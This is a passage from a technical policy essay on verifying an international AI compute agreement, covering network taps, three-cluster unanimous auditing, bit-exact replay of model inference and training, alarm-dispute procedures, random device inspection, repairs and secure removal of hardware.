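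For taps, replacing the card looks best. A new card can go through the same examination and random selection as the original, and the tap never needs a port that accepts new code. Replacing 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each would cost $750,000, which is small compared with the billions a data centre is worth. But replacement would take months, so the parties should also use two hashes from the start and keep approved spare cards with a different signature scheme. A new card's public key could still carry a message if the card had already seen the host's traffic, so each card has to create its keys before anyone connects it. The computers in the auditing environment accept new programs anyway, so making their algorithms replaceable adds little risk.

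### Unanimous or majority release

Once the keys are in place and the tests are complete, the clusters can start checking one another's verdicts. Cankaya's design releases a result only if all three clusters agree. The alternative is to release any result that two clusters agree on.

Suppose that each cluster gives a wrong answer in 1 audit out of 10,000, and that the faults are independent. Under unanimity, any single fault stops an audit, which happens with probability

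1 − (1 − 0.0001)^3 ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 times in 10,000. A majority rule goes wrong only if at least two clusters fail in the same audit. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is about

3 × 0.0001^2 = 0.00000003

or 3 in 100 million. Now suppose that a tenth of each cluster's faults have a cause that affects all three at once, such as an ambiguous line in the specification. Joint failures then happen at least 0.1 × 0.0001 of the time, or 1 in 100,000. At 1,000 audits a day, the figures are as follows.

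| | All faults independent | A tenth of faults shared |
|---|---|---|
| At least one cluster fails | Every 3 days | Every 4 days |
| At least two clusters fail together | Every 91 years | Every 100 days |

A small shared cause therefore makes joint failures more than 300 times as common. If the clusters all give the same wrong answer, neither rule will stop that answer.

Engineers already use redundant computers in aircraft, railways and spacecraft, as Cankaya notes, but mainly to survive faults. A majority rule suits an aircraft because it is dangerous for the flight computer to stop, and there is no reason to expect its parts to fail in a coordinated way. It suits an audit less well, because an audit can safely wait and the parties might well conspire.

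Under a majority rule, the host and the third party could collude to clear a violation over the inspector's objection. The inspector and the third party could collude to approve a "result" that contained some of the host's secrets, but the host could still physically block it because everything leaves through the host's gateway. A majority rule would therefore take away the inspector's veto but not the host's ability to block results.

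Unanimity is the better rule for releasing results, even though it gives each party a veto that it can abuse. Honest faults will rarely block a result, because the clusters can repeat a failed audit inside the room. Independent faults would stop both the audit and its repeat only about 9 times in 100 million, or once in 30 years at 1,000 audits a day. If the same audit fails twice, the cause is very probably a lasting defect or deliberate interference. The staff can then use a majority vote as a guide to which cluster to examine first.

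### Do separate devices fail separately?

The 91-year figure assumes that faults are independent, and the parties can't confirm it by testing. To show with 95% confidence that joint failures are as rare as 3 in 100 million, they would need about 100 million runs without one. At 1,000 runs a day, that would take 274 years. So they have to rely partly on evidence about how separately built systems fail.

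John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) provided the classic evidence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities, each working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. The programmers had often made mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

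The programmers were students and nobody was attacking the programs, so the factor of ten doesn't carry over directly to an AI audit. But it is still strong evidence against assuming that American and Chinese teams will make unrelated mistakes. If both teams work from the same specification, they may misread the same sentence, and they will share the bugs in any open-source library they both use.

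Deliberate differences can protect against particular attacks. N-variant systems, which Benjamin Cox and colleagues introduced in 2006, run several versions of a program on the same input and compare their behavior. In one design, two versions keep their data at memory addresses that never overlap. An attack that relies on a fixed address can succeed in one version but makes the other crash, which reveals the attack. This is strong protection against that type of attack, but the comparison would miss an arithmetic mistake that both versions make.

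Hardware prototypes also show that comparison is practical, but they don't show that failures are independent. In SAFER PATH, a small trusted component controls how a program runs on banks of untrusted processors. Cankaya notes that SAFER PATH's security relies on those processors being physically different. The prototype used identical cores, so a flaw in their design would have affected them all.

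In *A Touch of Evil* (2017), Vasilios Mavroudis and colleagues described Myst, a system that used more than a hundred off-the-shelf cryptographic chips. Myst splits a secret key among several chips, which sign messages together without any one of them ever holding the whole key. The chips are meant to come from suppliers that are unlikely to collude. Coordinating them added less than 1% to the computing needed for signing. This is encouraging for the inspector, who could split a tap's signing key among chips from different factories. But signing a message is a small, exactly defined task, so Myst doesn't show that separate suppliers can build AI servers with unrelated faults.

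The parties should therefore plan for shared faults. They can give the three teams different programming languages and libraries, and have a fourth team look for ambiguities in the specification. The wrong cases from step 5 should concentrate on unusual inputs, because the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment tended to fail together on those inputs.

### Getting identical answers from honest computers

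The cross-check also requires the three clusters to give identical answers when all of them are honest. Even slight differences would block every audit, and tolerating them would leave the host room for hidden messages.

Rounding is the main obstacle. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit number format whose largest value is 65,504. If a computer adds 65,504 and −65,504 and then adds 1, it gets 1. If it adds −65,504 and 1 first, the exact sum is −65,503, which the format can't hold. The computer rounds this to −65,504 and gets 0 after adding 65,504. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and different chips use different orders. In another example, one short multiplication gives 0 on an NVIDIA L40S chip and 0.0020 on an A100.

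The errors are repeatable, though. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran finished models on rented NVIDIA chips with ordinary, unmodified software. The results matched bit for bit, even on different physical chips, when the runs used the same chip type, software, number format, way of dividing the model among chips, and number of requests processed together. The only true randomness came from a few routines in which parallel parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. A host can avoid those routines.

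Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates NVIDIA's rounding on an ordinary processor, so the auditing computers don't need the host's type of chip. It reproduced one main part of a 4-billion-parameter model, the attention block, with no differences in 71 million intermediate values. It also reproduced the other main part, the feed-forward block, exactly for four types of NVIDIA chip. The program covers only NVIDIA chips and doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and include most leading models. Adding these models looks like a matter of engineering, since Cankaya found no new kind of arithmetic in the one examined.

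The computing power needed also looks manageable. Cankaya considers a daily sample of 3,200 requests to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, with an average of 6,000 tokens per request. Three server processors could do the basic arithmetic, and Cankaya expects that imitating the rounding would take at least ten times as many. With about 30 processors, a party would then have a 96% chance of catching a host that falsified 0.1% of its records. A party with no AI chips could therefore still rerun the host's calculations, though screening the results with a large AI model would need more computing power.

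Exact replay creates a new risk of shared faults, because the easiest way to get identical answers is for all three clusters to run the same imitation program. A bug or backdoor in that program would affect every verdict. The parties should write separate programs and test them against real chips. Badash and colleagues show that more than one team can do this. Their program exactly reproduced large matrix multiplications for three generations of NVIDIA chips and three number formats, although matrix multiplication is only part of what a model does.

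Any software update on the host's side requires repeating the known cases. When Cankaya compared two versions of NVIDIA's software, the models' internal values differed by 1% to 5%, so a cluster set up for the old version would report a mismatch for every honest record.

### Why training is harder to replay

Training adds calculations that work backwards through the model and combine results from many chips. Common software for these calculations uses more of the routines whose order varies. Each step also starts from the result of the previous one, so a tiny early rounding difference can grow and produce a different model. To repeat one step, the auditing computers need the model's weights at that point, the optimiser's internal values (which control the size of each update), the state of the random-number generator and the exact batch of data.

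Xia and colleagues exactly replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model, and in this case it changed only a small set of added parameters. The replay needed the same type of chip and the same software as the original run. For a 7-billion-parameter model, record-keeping and the settings that made training repeatable together increased the running time by 13% to 50%, depending on the length of the text.

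Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, went further by training a whole model from scratch in a way that anyone can check. They trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens in about a month, using 48 NVIDIA chips. An auditor can replay any of the 80,957 training steps on one machine and get exactly the same bits, whether the machine has an NVIDIA chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple chip. To make this possible, the team fixed the order of every addition, which made training about five times slower than with well-optimised standard software.

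AI companies would not accept a fivefold slowdown for a treaty that aims to add less than 10% to costs. Replaying training on the same type of chip, as Xia and colleagues did, is more realistic for large models, but the smallest overhead they measured at 7 billion parameters was still above 10%.

Random sampling also works less well for training. A host that misuses a finished model at scale has to falsify many records, so a few thousand checks will probably catch it. But one altered training step can affect every later step, and those later steps will pass their checks because the chips calculated them correctly from the altered model. If a host tampered with one step out of 80,957, a random check of 3,000 steps would have less than a 4% chance of finding it. The agreement should start with the use of finished models, where exact replay is close to practical.

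### Using an accelerator that nobody trusts

Rerunning recent work on the host's type of chip is faster than emulating that chip, but the inspector may have no trusted source of such chips. Separating the instructor from the executor lets the inspector use a chip that the host may have compromised. The instructor checks the package against the tap's hashes, passes the executor only the model, the prompt and the settings, and compares the executor's result with the claimed answer bit for bit.

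Suppose the host claims that a permitted model wrote an answer that really came from a forbidden one. To hide this, a compromised executor would have to return the forbidden model's answer, but it doesn't have that answer. If it runs the permitted model or makes up an answer, the comparison fails. A compromised executor therefore can't easily make a false record pass, though it can still spoil an honest audit.

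Checking a long answer all at once is faster than generating it again word by word, but it requires giving the executor the answer. The instructor can instead withhold a hash of the model's internal values after the last token, which Cankaya suggests recording. These values depend on the whole calculation, so the executor has to do the work to produce them, even if it has the answer.

This protection fails if the host can get the withheld information to the executor by another route. The host could most obviously hide it in the other requests that the chips processed at the same time, because an exact rerun needs the same number of requests of the same length. In Cankaya's tests, the wording of those other requests never affected the result. The instructor could therefore replace them with random text of the same length, after testing that this works for the model being used. The instructor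 should also reject any file with unused space, and the cabinet's shielding has to keep out radio signals.

Hiding the claimed answer doesn't help with the final screening, when an AI model reads a conversation and decides whether the use was forbidden, because the executor can answer "permitted" every time without knowing the claimed answer. Planted violations would expose an executor that always does this, but not one that wrongly approves a conversation only when it contains a code word known to the host. For this screening, the inspector depends on the other two clusters having different chips and software, and on at least one of them giving a different answer.

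## Handling alarms, repairs and removal

Once the host has admitted its real models, some audits will fail and the two sides will have to work out why. Suppose the inspector challenges a hash from last month, and the plaintext the host supplies doesn't match it. The host may have swapped the data to hide a forbidden job. But a cosmic ray could have flipped a bit in the host's storage, or the auditing software could have mishandled a packet that the network sent twice.

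### Why mismatches are hard to interpret

All of these causes leave the same evidence, two hashes that differ, so the inspector can't tell a tiny error from a complete substitution.

Ignoring such alarms gives a cheater a ready excuse and leaves the inspector unable to vouch for its own results. Tolk and Zendel note that people often ask whether anyone has tried to tamper with the IAEA's equipment, and write that without adequate protection the only valid answer is "I don't know". Treating every alarm as a violation is just as dangerous, because false alarms would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical signs.

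The timing of a mismatch can help narrow down its cause. The host compares each hash with its own copy of the traffic soon after the tap produces it, so a fault in the tap should show up almost at once. The agreement could require the host to report these mismatches immediately, before anyone knows which records the inspector will challenge. A mismatch that first appears in an audit would then point to the host's storage, the auditing software, or a host that changed the data or failed to report an earlier mismatch.

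The clusters can also look for a single flipped bit. A group of 100 packets of 200 bytes each contains 160,000 bits. A cluster can flip each bit in turn and hash the result, which should take an ordinary processor less than a minute. If one of the flips restores the recorded hash, the host had the right data apart from one damaged bit. A forger couldn't fake this without data that matches the original hash. Finding no such flip proves little, because a failing disk can damage thousands of bits at once.

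### What to do when a check fails

The parties should agree on a procedure before the first failure. It could run as follows.

1. The clusters withhold the result. The taps keep recording and other audits continue, so one fault doesn't close the data centre.
2. Each cluster saves its logs and the contents of its memory to drives that stay in the room. Both sides seal the cabinets, and nobody opens a device alone.
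3. The clusters repeat the audit. If it fails again, the staff connect a spare that both sides approved before the dispute, and try once more.
4. If the cause is still unclear, the host discloses more, one agreed step at a time.
5. By a fixed deadline, the two sides sign a finding.

The repeat in step 3 often shows where to look next.

| Result of the repeat | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
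| Every cluster now agrees | A passing fault, or a deliberate one | Record it and count it against the fault budget |
| One cluster still disagrees, but its spare agrees with the others | A defect in that machine, or tampering | Keep the machine sealed for a joint examination |
| The spare disagrees too | A software error, an ambiguous specification, or a flaw in that supplier's design | Find the exact calculation in dispute |
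| The clusters agree with one another but not with the host's record | A false record, a missing setting, or damaged storage | Give the host a few days to supply what is missing |

Nobody has to read the whole job to find the disputed calculation. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a method for disputes about training in which an auditor repeats the training and stores the model's weights in a tree of hashes. A binary search then finds the exact step where the auditor's record and the trainer's diverge. If the two records match halfway through, the error lies in the second half, and each further comparison halves the number of steps left to search.

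The clusters could search a single answer in the same way. A model with 100 layers that produces 8,000 tokens has 800,000 intermediate results, one per layer for each token, and 20 comparisons are enough to find the first one that differs. The search can stay inside the room. It works well when the clusters disagree with one another, because each can produce its own intermediate results. It helps less when they all disagree with the host, unless the host recorded its intermediate results when it produced the answer.

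If that doesn't settle the matter, someone has to look at the content. *If you can't trust then verify* suggests that a neutral third party's computer inside the room could judge how serious the apparent violation is, or that a team of people could analyse the data in person. The host will want the human team to be the last resort, because a trained person can memorise a 256-bit key, which is only 64 characters in hexadecimal. The host's cluster should therefore remove keys and passwords from anything that people will read, and the other clusters should check that it removed nothing else.

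The procedure should aim to end reliably in a finding of either technical error or malice, as Cankaya wants. No procedure can guarantee this, so the parties also need a finding of "unexplained" and a rule for what follows. Suppose tests show that an honest system leaves about four unexplained mismatches a year. Twelve or more would then occur by chance in fewer than one year in a thousand. The agreement could let the inspector double its audits after eight mismatches in a year and demand a full investigation after twelve.

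An unexplained mismatch is also easier to judge alongside other evidence. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the IAEA compares what a state declares, what the agency collects itself, and other information such as news reports and trade data, and draws conclusions about each state roughly once a year. An AI inspectorate could similarly compare a run of mismatches with the site's electricity use and chip purchases. According to Tolk and Zendel, the IAEA may also use data from an operator's untrusted equipment to check consistency. The host's maintenance records could therefore support an innocent explanation, but not prove it.

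### Cheating under cover of false alarms

Critics of Cankaya's overview doubt that any of this will deter a patient cheater. They mainly object to the final screening, in which an AI model decides whether a use was forbidden. The reader who warned that a host could hide its violations among false alarms thought capturing the evidence was at least an engineering problem, but added, "I don't see what you'd build to fix attribution." Another reader made a similar point, contrasting AI screeners with hard rules such as a list of permitted models.

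Cankaya replied to the first reader about exact reruns, but nobody in the discussion replied directly about false alarms. The nearest answer is the overview's call for testing and an agreed procedure. The overview also says that AI screeners need a low false-alarm rate and lists their accuracy as an open question.

Suppose the clusters screen 10,000 conversations a day and the screener wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 innocent ones, producing about 10 false alarms a day. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is forbidden and the screener catches 90% of those, it also raises 0.9 real alarms a day on average. Only about 8% of the alarms are real, so an inspector who investigates a few of them may well find nothing.

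Cheating is harder to hide in the total number of alarms. In a month, the inspector expects 300 false alarms, give or take about 17, and the cheating adds 27, which isn't enough to stand out. In a year, the inspector expects 3,650, give or take about 60, and the cheating adds more than 300, which chance could hardly explain. So the critics are right about individual alarms, but a cheater who hides among false alarms for long enough will still raise the average noticeably.

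This works only if the inspector knows the normal rate precisely. If the true rate were 1.1 per 1,000 instead of 1, innocent alarms would account for the whole increase. The rate could also change whenever customers use the model differently, and a host could deliberately raise it by sending innocent conversations that look suspicious. The inspector would need to keep measuring the rate with fresh test conversations.

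A failed rerun should be taken more seriously than a screening flag. Cankaya found that rounding errors are repeatable, so an honest rerun should almost never fail, and one repeated failure is serious evidence that something is wrong. A screening flag is only a reason to look closer. Anthropic takes a similarly cautious approach with Clio, which it uses to analyse how customers use its Claude models. Cankaya reports that Clio catches coordinated misuse, but that Anthropic deliberately keeps its findings separate from automatic enforcement.

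### Getting an alarm out of the building

Any alarm from the inspector's devices has to pass through the host's gateway, so a dishonest host could block it. The devices can avoid this problem by regularly sending an all-clear from a chain of hashes, because blocking the all-clear only makes the inspectors come sooner.

The parties still have to decide how often to send the all-clear. A daily message could leave the inspector unaware of a break-in for a day, while an hourly one gives a malicious device more chances to signal. The extra leakage is small if the device can't resume after it stops. Over a year of hourly messages, it could then signal only by stopping in one of 8,760 hours or not stopping at all, which conveys about 13 bits, compared with 8.5 bits for daily messages. If the device could stop and restart freely, it could send one bit an hour, enough for 34 encryption keys a year.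 The host's gateway should therefore refuse all further messages from a device that has missed one, until both sides have visited the device.

A digger that cuts the cable would also set off the alarm. To reduce such false alarms, the host's gateway can send copies of each message by two separate routes. The gateway should make the copies, because a malicious device that controlled both routes could signal by using only one of them.

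Cankaya asks whether the inspector should have a representative in or near the data centre to receive the messages. With a staffed post like the one at Votkinsk, the inspector would have to protect only a few hundred metres of fibre. The staff would also be close enough to respond to alarms, which are of little use otherwise.

For messages that travel farther, the running summary that each tap signs would reveal any missing hash. Cankaya suggests building it as a "Merkle mountain range", a set of hash trees that grows as the tap adds new hashes. The host could hide a dropped hash only by also blocking every later signature, which the inspector would notice.

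The host could also learn from an alarm what set it off. Tolk and Zendel say that when a motion sensor switches on a camera, the designers must disguise the signal between the two, or an adversary could learn how sensitive the sensor is. In a data centre, the host could learn the same thing by nudging a cabinet and watching for the all-clear to stop. Each attempt would bring an inspection, so the host would probably rather experiment on a replica. The inspector can make the replica less useful by setting each sensor's sensitivity at random, within limits that both sides accept.

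### Inspecting the devices again

A sensor may miss an intrusion, so the inspectors also need to re-examine devices at random. The formula for sampling audit records works for devices too. If a fraction *p* of them is faulty and each check would find the fault, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one faulty device is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Setting this to 95% gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. Cankaya gives figures for several sample sizes.

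| Clean checks | With 95% confidence, faulty share is below | Chance of a hit if 0.1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 99.995% |

The formula suits network taps quite well, because there are many of them and a cheating host may have to alter several. Suppose a site has 100,000 AI chips and 400 taps, one for every 250 chips. If the site's computing is spread evenly across the chips, the host would have to alter 20 taps to hide 5% of it. An inspector who checks 10 random taps a week would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered tap within six weeks. If the host altered only one tap, the inspector would have a 73% chance of finding it within a year.

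These figures assume that the host leaves the altered taps in place and that every check of an altered tap finds the alteration. If a check finds it only with probability *d*, the chance of a hit falls to 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*. With *d* = 0.1, the six weeks become more than a year. Brotz recommends measuring how well inspection methods work by having one organisation run blind tests on another's designs. The inspector could include altered taps in these tests to estimate *d*, and unaltered taps to estimate the false-alarm rate.

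The two sides should choose which taps to inspect by a joint random draw just before each visit, and the inspectors should reach those taps within the hour. With a day's warning, a host that had swapped the taps could put the originals back.

The formula is of little use for the three clusters in the auditing environment. Claiming that fewer than 0.1% of three machines are faulty means claiming that none are, and inspectors can support that only by checking all three. If one cluster had been altered, checking one at random would find it only a third of the time. The clusters also come from different suppliers, so inspectors can't infer anything about the Chinese cluster from a clean result for the American one. Checking the same cluster 3,000 times can't substitute for a large sample either, because a method that can't detect a particular change will miss it every time.

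Three thousand clean audits don't solve this either, because they limit the share of false records only if the clusters that ran them were honest. The room therefore depends on continuous guarding and several different methods of inspection.

### Repairs and updates

A repair gives someone a reason to open a device, and so a chance to tamper with it. Brotz's rule about sole control applies again, so the simplest policy is to treat every repair as a new installation, with the same custody record and tests.

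Replacing a tap is usually better than repairing it. If 400 taps last ten years on average, about 40 will fail each year. If a new batch takes six months to approve and deliver, the site needs to store about 28 spares for a 95% chance of not running out. The spares need to be guarded and kept under both sides' seals from the day they arrive.

In the auditing environment, suppliers should put the parts that wear out first, such as fans and power supplies, outside the sealed case, so that replacing them is routine and both sides can watch. If a fault lies inside the case, the owner's technician can repair it in front of the host's staff, but neither the removed parts nor the technician's tools may leave the room. A diagnostic laptop plugged into the inspector's cluster may contain the host's secrets afterward, so the room should have its own diagnostic computer that never leaves.

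Both sides must sign each software update, and the instructor checks the signatures before it runs a program. The signatures should also cover a version number, and the instructor should reject any number lower than the current one. Otherwise an attacker could reload an old version that both sides had signed before someone discovered a flaw in it.

An update also makes the software harder to check. Brotz distinguishes an exact comparison, in which any difference from a trusted copy counts as a failure, from a functional comparison, in which experts judge whether a new version does everything it should and nothing more. Functional comparison leaves more doubt than exact comparison, which leaves very little, and many of the tools for functional comparison don't exist yet. An update makes the old trusted copy useless, so the experts have to make a functional comparison before they have a new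 trusted copy. Frequent small updates would therefore reduce the host's confidence over time, and a few large ones a year might be better.

Each side could abuse its veto by refusing to sign an update. The host might block one that would expose its cheating, and the inspector might block one that closes a leak. The agreement could respond by pausing the audits. This would do limited harm, because the taps keep recording and the hashes commit the host to what it must produce later, so the clusters can catch up when the dispute is over. But Cankaya notes that deterrence depends on timely consequences, so the pause needs a limit of perhaps a month.

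The same hashes let the parties recheck old records with better software. If a new version no longer reports a mismatch that the old one did, the cause was probably a software error. A cheater also risks being caught by future software for as long as the host has to keep the plaintext.

A failed tap is more urgent because nobody can recreate the records it misses. Its link should therefore stop until an approved spare takes over.

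### Removing devices that have handled secrets

Removing a device could cause the largest leak in the system's life. A one-terabyte model would take centuries to leak through a channel of one kilobit per second, but it fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, which could leave the site inside a removed device. The host will therefore want to keep or destroy any device that has handled its secrets.

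But a host that had altered the inspector's cluster would be glad to see it shredded, because the evidence would go too.

Nuclear inspectors have mostly tried to avoid this conflict by leaving as few secrets as possible in the equipment. One of MacArthur and colleagues' design rules is that a measuring system must be unclassified when switched off, with no component that keeps sensitive information. The inspector takes home an identical copy that has never measured a secret object. They don't say what should happen to the machine that did the measuring. The rule for erasing CargoScan images that extended outside the permitted zone served the same purpose. Tolk and Zendel require equipment that stays behind between visits to be in a sealed, tamper-indicating enclosure whenever an adversary might reach it.

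These methods carry over only partly. The twin can show what the inspector's cluster was like when it arrived, but not what the host did to it afterwards. The suppliers could leave out permanent drives and load the software from a read-only disc at each start. An honest cluster would then lose nearly everything when someone cut the power, but a malicious one could still have a hidden memory chip.

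Cankaya describes a way to wipe memory and prove that it was wiped, intended mainly for the host's own servers. The examiner fills the machine with random data that it can't compress, then asks for randomly chosen pieces back. A machine that returns every requested piece has no room for anything else, as long as it can't use another machine's memory. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers, and hours for their drives. In an early test by Amodo, wiping one rack reportedly took about a day and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

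Wiping also works only on memory that the examiner knows about. Drives contain spare cells that users can't normally reach, and Cankaya lists such leftover capacity as an open question. So wiping helps guard against data left behind by accident, but the host shouldn't rely on it to clear a foreign computer for export.

A better arrangement is to separate the parts that hold secrets from the parts that show tampering.

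| Part | What it could still hold | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Splitters and fibre | Nothing, once both sides have checked for hidden electronics | Either side may take them for examination |
| Cabinets, locks and seals | Nothing, after the same check | The inspector takes them home to look for signs of entry |
| Taps | Fragments of traffic, signing keys | Joint examination on site, then destruction |
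| Auditing clusters | Model weights and customers' text | Sealed storage on site, joint examination, then destruction |

This gives the inspector evidence of a break-in without revealing the secrets. It doesn't help if the host got past the cabinet without leaving a mark, so the inspector also needs to examine the electronics before anyone destroys them. Both sides could do this together inside the room, using instruments that stay there, and only a signed finding would leave. Full examination is realistic for the small chips in taps and instructors. For the largest AI chips, the inspector could only check the circuit boards and look for added parts.

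The two sides could also wait. A three-year-old model is worth much less to a thief, so the host might allow a more thorough examination of a cluster that has spent those years in sealed storage. But customers' medical records stay sensitive for longer, and a finding of tampering would come years late.

Whatever the parties decide, they need to account for every part. The IAEA requires nuclear plants to list all their material by type, quantity, form and location, with any changes since the last report. Krawec suggests similar inventories for data-centre hardware, but rates them hard to introduce without a central authority. A list of the monitoring devices alone would be much easier, because both sides already sign for each delivery. Every drive that came in should be in use, in storage, listed as destroyed, or recorded on a signed export form. If one is missing, the host should assume that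 the data on it has left the building.

The inspector may want to audit traffic months after the taps recorded it, so the auditing environment should stay after the taps are removed, until the last records have passed the agreed retention period. Both sides should close an investigation before they destroy any device involved in it.

If relations collapse, the host could send the inspectors home overnight and keep everything in the building. The inspector should therefore assume from the start that the host will one day take each device apart at leisure. The only secrets in a device should be keys that it erases when someone opens the case. Each device should have its own keys, so that the loss of one site doesn't help the host forge records from another.
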